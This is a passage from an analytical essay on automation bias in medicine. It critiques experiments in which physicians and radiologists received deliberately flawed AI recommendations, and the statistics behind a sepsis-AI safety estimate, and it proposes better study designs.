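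The experiment doesn't establish whether the many poor recommendations put these physicians on guard, because no group saw mostly good advice. The choice of cases also determined the error rate. Sivaraman and colleagues had first tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients and found that it improved on the original treatment overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then used only complex cases in the experiment. On a ward, a physician might see good advice for many ordinary patients and be less prepared for a poor recommendation for a complex one.

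The share of patients who have the disease can also distort results. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, set out to study this problem with a set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a large Swedish screening trial in which radiologists in the standard arm found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. Radiologists who know that cancer is common in a test set will probably look harder at an image that the AI labels normal. They may also accept more of its false alarms.

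### Physicians with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

A trial can keep the order of cases from distorting its main result by giving wrong advice to only one of two groups. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe their plan for such a trial, with physicians in Pakistan, in *Trust or Verify?* and report the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases for 22 physicians, and left all the recommendations unaltered for the 22 in the control group.

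The protocol called for cases in random order, so that physicians couldn't detect a pattern, and for subtle but identifiable errors. It didn't require the first cases to have safe advice, so if the order was fully random, about half of the physicians in the error group saw a flawed recommendation in their first case. They had less opportunity to build trust during the session than the radiologists in the mammography experiment.

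Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The control group averaged 84.9% and the group shown errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the control group and 76.1% of the time in the group shown errors.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted difference in those cases must have been about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected by the errors, the difference among those who consulted it would be about 40 points. A study that forced every physician to read the advice could therefore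 report much more automation bias, even if its physicians were no easier to mislead.

But errors may also have affected the other three cases. A physician who spotted an error in the second case might have ignored good advice in the third and so scored lower. Some of the 14 points would then be due to lost trust rather than automation bias. If everyone in the group with errors saw them in the same three cases, Qazi and colleagues could check this by comparing the two groups on the other three. A lower score in the group with errors would be a carry-over effect.

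The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so its main figure, like the mammography results, is the difference between good advice and partly bad advice, not the harm relative to working alone. Sánchez classifies evidence from simulated reading experiments, and from trials without the necessary comparison, as a signal for further research, not a demonstrated effect. That seems fair for the size of the effect, but it would be too cautious about whether wrong advice can mislead trained physicians, since random assignment makes the inserted errors by far the most likely cause of the difference.

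### What participants learn before they start

Telling participants how accurate a system is can build trust as a run of correct cases does, but faster. Someone who believes a figure like the 96% in the heart-sound briefing should give it more weight than ten cases of their own, and should hesitate to abandon it after a few surprising results. The more cautious briefing at Imperial may partly explain why doctors there rejected so much advice, though the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

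Physicians can still show automation bias after longer preparation. All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether information about the AI's accuracy reduces automation bias. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the rating. The group that saw the accuracy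 information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects. The traffic light probably had the larger effect, because a general accuracy figure can't show which of the six recommendations is wrong.

The benefit of a warning light also depends on the AI's error rate. Suppose the light comes on for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, 89% of the warnings are justified, but if 2% are wrong, only 14% of the warnings are, and physicians may learn to ignore the light.

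A simple warning may reduce the lasting effects of AI errors more than the immediate ones. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 paper, reports experiments with non-clinicians, similar to those in which people inherited an AI's errors. In the third experiment, people who had been warned made errors on 32% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 35% for those who hadn't. In the next phase, they made errors on 15% of the same kind of sample with a warning and 24% without. People who had worked without the AI made errors on 4% of such samples in the first of these phases and 6% in the next.

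Festor and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a short briefing on the benefits, limits and legal position of AI could have prevented the nurse from persuading two junior doctors to accept unsafe advice. After the experiment, they told all the doctors that the recommendations were artificial, so that the experience wouldn't bias their opinion of real systems, a bias that could carry over into their work.

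### From a laboratory rate to a safety claim

A University of York report on the sepsis project estimates that 99.8% of patients would get safe treatment from doctors working with the AI. The estimate comes from multiplying three percentages:

16% × 12% × 8% = 0.15%

The first two figures can be calculated from Festor, Jia and colleagues' (2022) analysis of hospital records, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four dangerous situations, such as very low blood pressure, and an unsafe response to each, such as giving no blood-pressure drug and little or no fluid. Counted separately, these situations made up about 158,000 of 984,269 decision points, or 16%. After the researchers retrained the AI to avoid the unsafe responses, it still recommended one 18,929 times, or in 12% of the dangerous situations. The 8% is the share of unsafe recommendations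 that the Imperial doctors neither stopped nor referred to a colleague.

If we count only the recommendations that doctors stopped themselves, the share they missed rises from 8% to 17%. The next table also includes a hypothetical 50% and the result if doctors never stopped anything.

| Unsafe advice missed | Unsafe treatments per 100,000 decisions | Decisions with safe treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 154 | 99.85% |
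| 17% | 326 | 99.67% |
| 50% | 960 | 99.04% |
| 100% | 1,920 | 98.08% |

The percentage of safe decisions hardly changes, because about 98% of the AI's advice is safe before any doctor looks at it. A figure above 99% is therefore weak evidence that doctors are good at catching unsafe advice. The number of unsafe treatments is much more informative, and it rises sixfold between the first row and the third.

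The calculation is also per decision, and each patient in intensive care needs many. If each patient had 20 decisions, and unsafe treatments occurred independently, 97% of patients would receive no unsafe treatment at the 8% miss rate, 94% at 17% and 82% at 50%. Unsafe treatments probably cluster in the same patients, so these percentages would be higher in practice.

A more basic problem is that the 8% comes from an experiment in which a third of the advice was unsafe, while the retrained AI gave unsafe advice at about 1.9% of decision points. If doctors become less watchful when danger is rare, they would miss more than 8% of the retrained AI's unsafe advice. In the signal detection model, the imaginary doctor already misses about half of the unsafe advice when 10% of the advice is unsafe.

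The unsafe advice also differs in kind from the extreme doses at Imperial. In the hospital records, when blood pressure was very low, clinicians gave no blood-pressure drug and little or no fluid 54% of the time. Doctors are unlikely to stop 92% of recommendations to do what clinicians so often do unprompted. Festor, Jia and colleagues suggest that some of these clinicians were tolerating low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. In that case, the advice wasn't always unsafe, and the 12% is too high. Either way, the Imperial miss rate doesn't apply to this kind of advice.

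Finally, the York estimate leaves out what doctors do after rejecting *safe* advice. At Imperial, doctors said they would stop 29% of safe recommendations. Clinicians in the hospital records made one of the four unsafe decisions about 2.2% of the time. If doctors replaced 29% of the AI's safe recommendations with their own decisions, and 2.2% of those were unsafe, they would add about 620 unsafe treatments per 100,000 decisions, four times the 154 in the York estimate. The total would still be well below the clinicians' own 2,200 per 100,000, so the AI might still make treatment safer.

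### What researchers should measure and publish

The most useful figure for a hospital is how often clinicians accept the first unsafe recommendation they see. If an AI gives unsafe advice in 2% of cases, a clinician will see an average of 49 sound recommendations before the first unsafe one. The first-error figure will often be imprecise because each clinician provides only one answer. With 27 radiologists, the margin of error can be up to about 19 percentage points. Researchers should still report the figure separately, with its margin of error, alongside the average over all errors.

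Researchers should also publish the trial matrix, as the Imperial group did, and preferably a data file with one row per answer. Each row should record the participant, the patient, the case's position in the sequence, whether the advice was unsafe, how many unsafe recommendations the participant had already seen, and which of those the participant had accepted. Others could then check whether behaviour changed after the first unsafe recommendation, even if the original study didn't examine this.

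With such a file, a statistical model can include both position in the sequence and previous exposure to unsafe advice, but it can separate their effects only if different people meet the errors at different points. Schlicker and colleagues used one fixed order of blocks and acknowledge that they can't rule out order effects, which a more elaborate analysis wouldn't fix.

The model must also allow for repeated answers from the same person. In the mammography experiment, the 324 readings with wrong suggestions came from 27 radiologists. If any two of these answers from the same radiologist had a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent answers would be 324 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.2), or about 100. Dratsch and colleagues used repeated-measures tests, which are designed for such data, but the Imperial study used simple comparisons of proportions, which are not.

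Studies should measure trust separately from behaviour, and the timing of the question matters. Choudhury and colleagues put the accept-or-reject question before the trust questions so that participants would decide before they reflected on their trust. But all the questions were on one screen, so participants could still read ahead or change their answer, which separate screens would prevent. Participants should also give a second rating, of the system as a whole, after any feedback and before the next patient, as in the pharmacist experiments. Researchers could then see whether a loss of trust came before a change in behaviour.

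Researchers have to vary the error rate to find out how much a high one distorts the results. For example, two groups of clinicians could each read 40 cases with AI advice that is wrong in 2 cases for the first group and 12 for the second. The last case would be identical for both groups, with the same wrong recommendation. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second accepted it, about 90 clinicians per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group with an intermediate error rate would help show whether the share of clinicians who accept wrong advice rises steadily as errors become rarer. A hospital would need to know this before applying the results to a system that is wrong in 1 case in 100.
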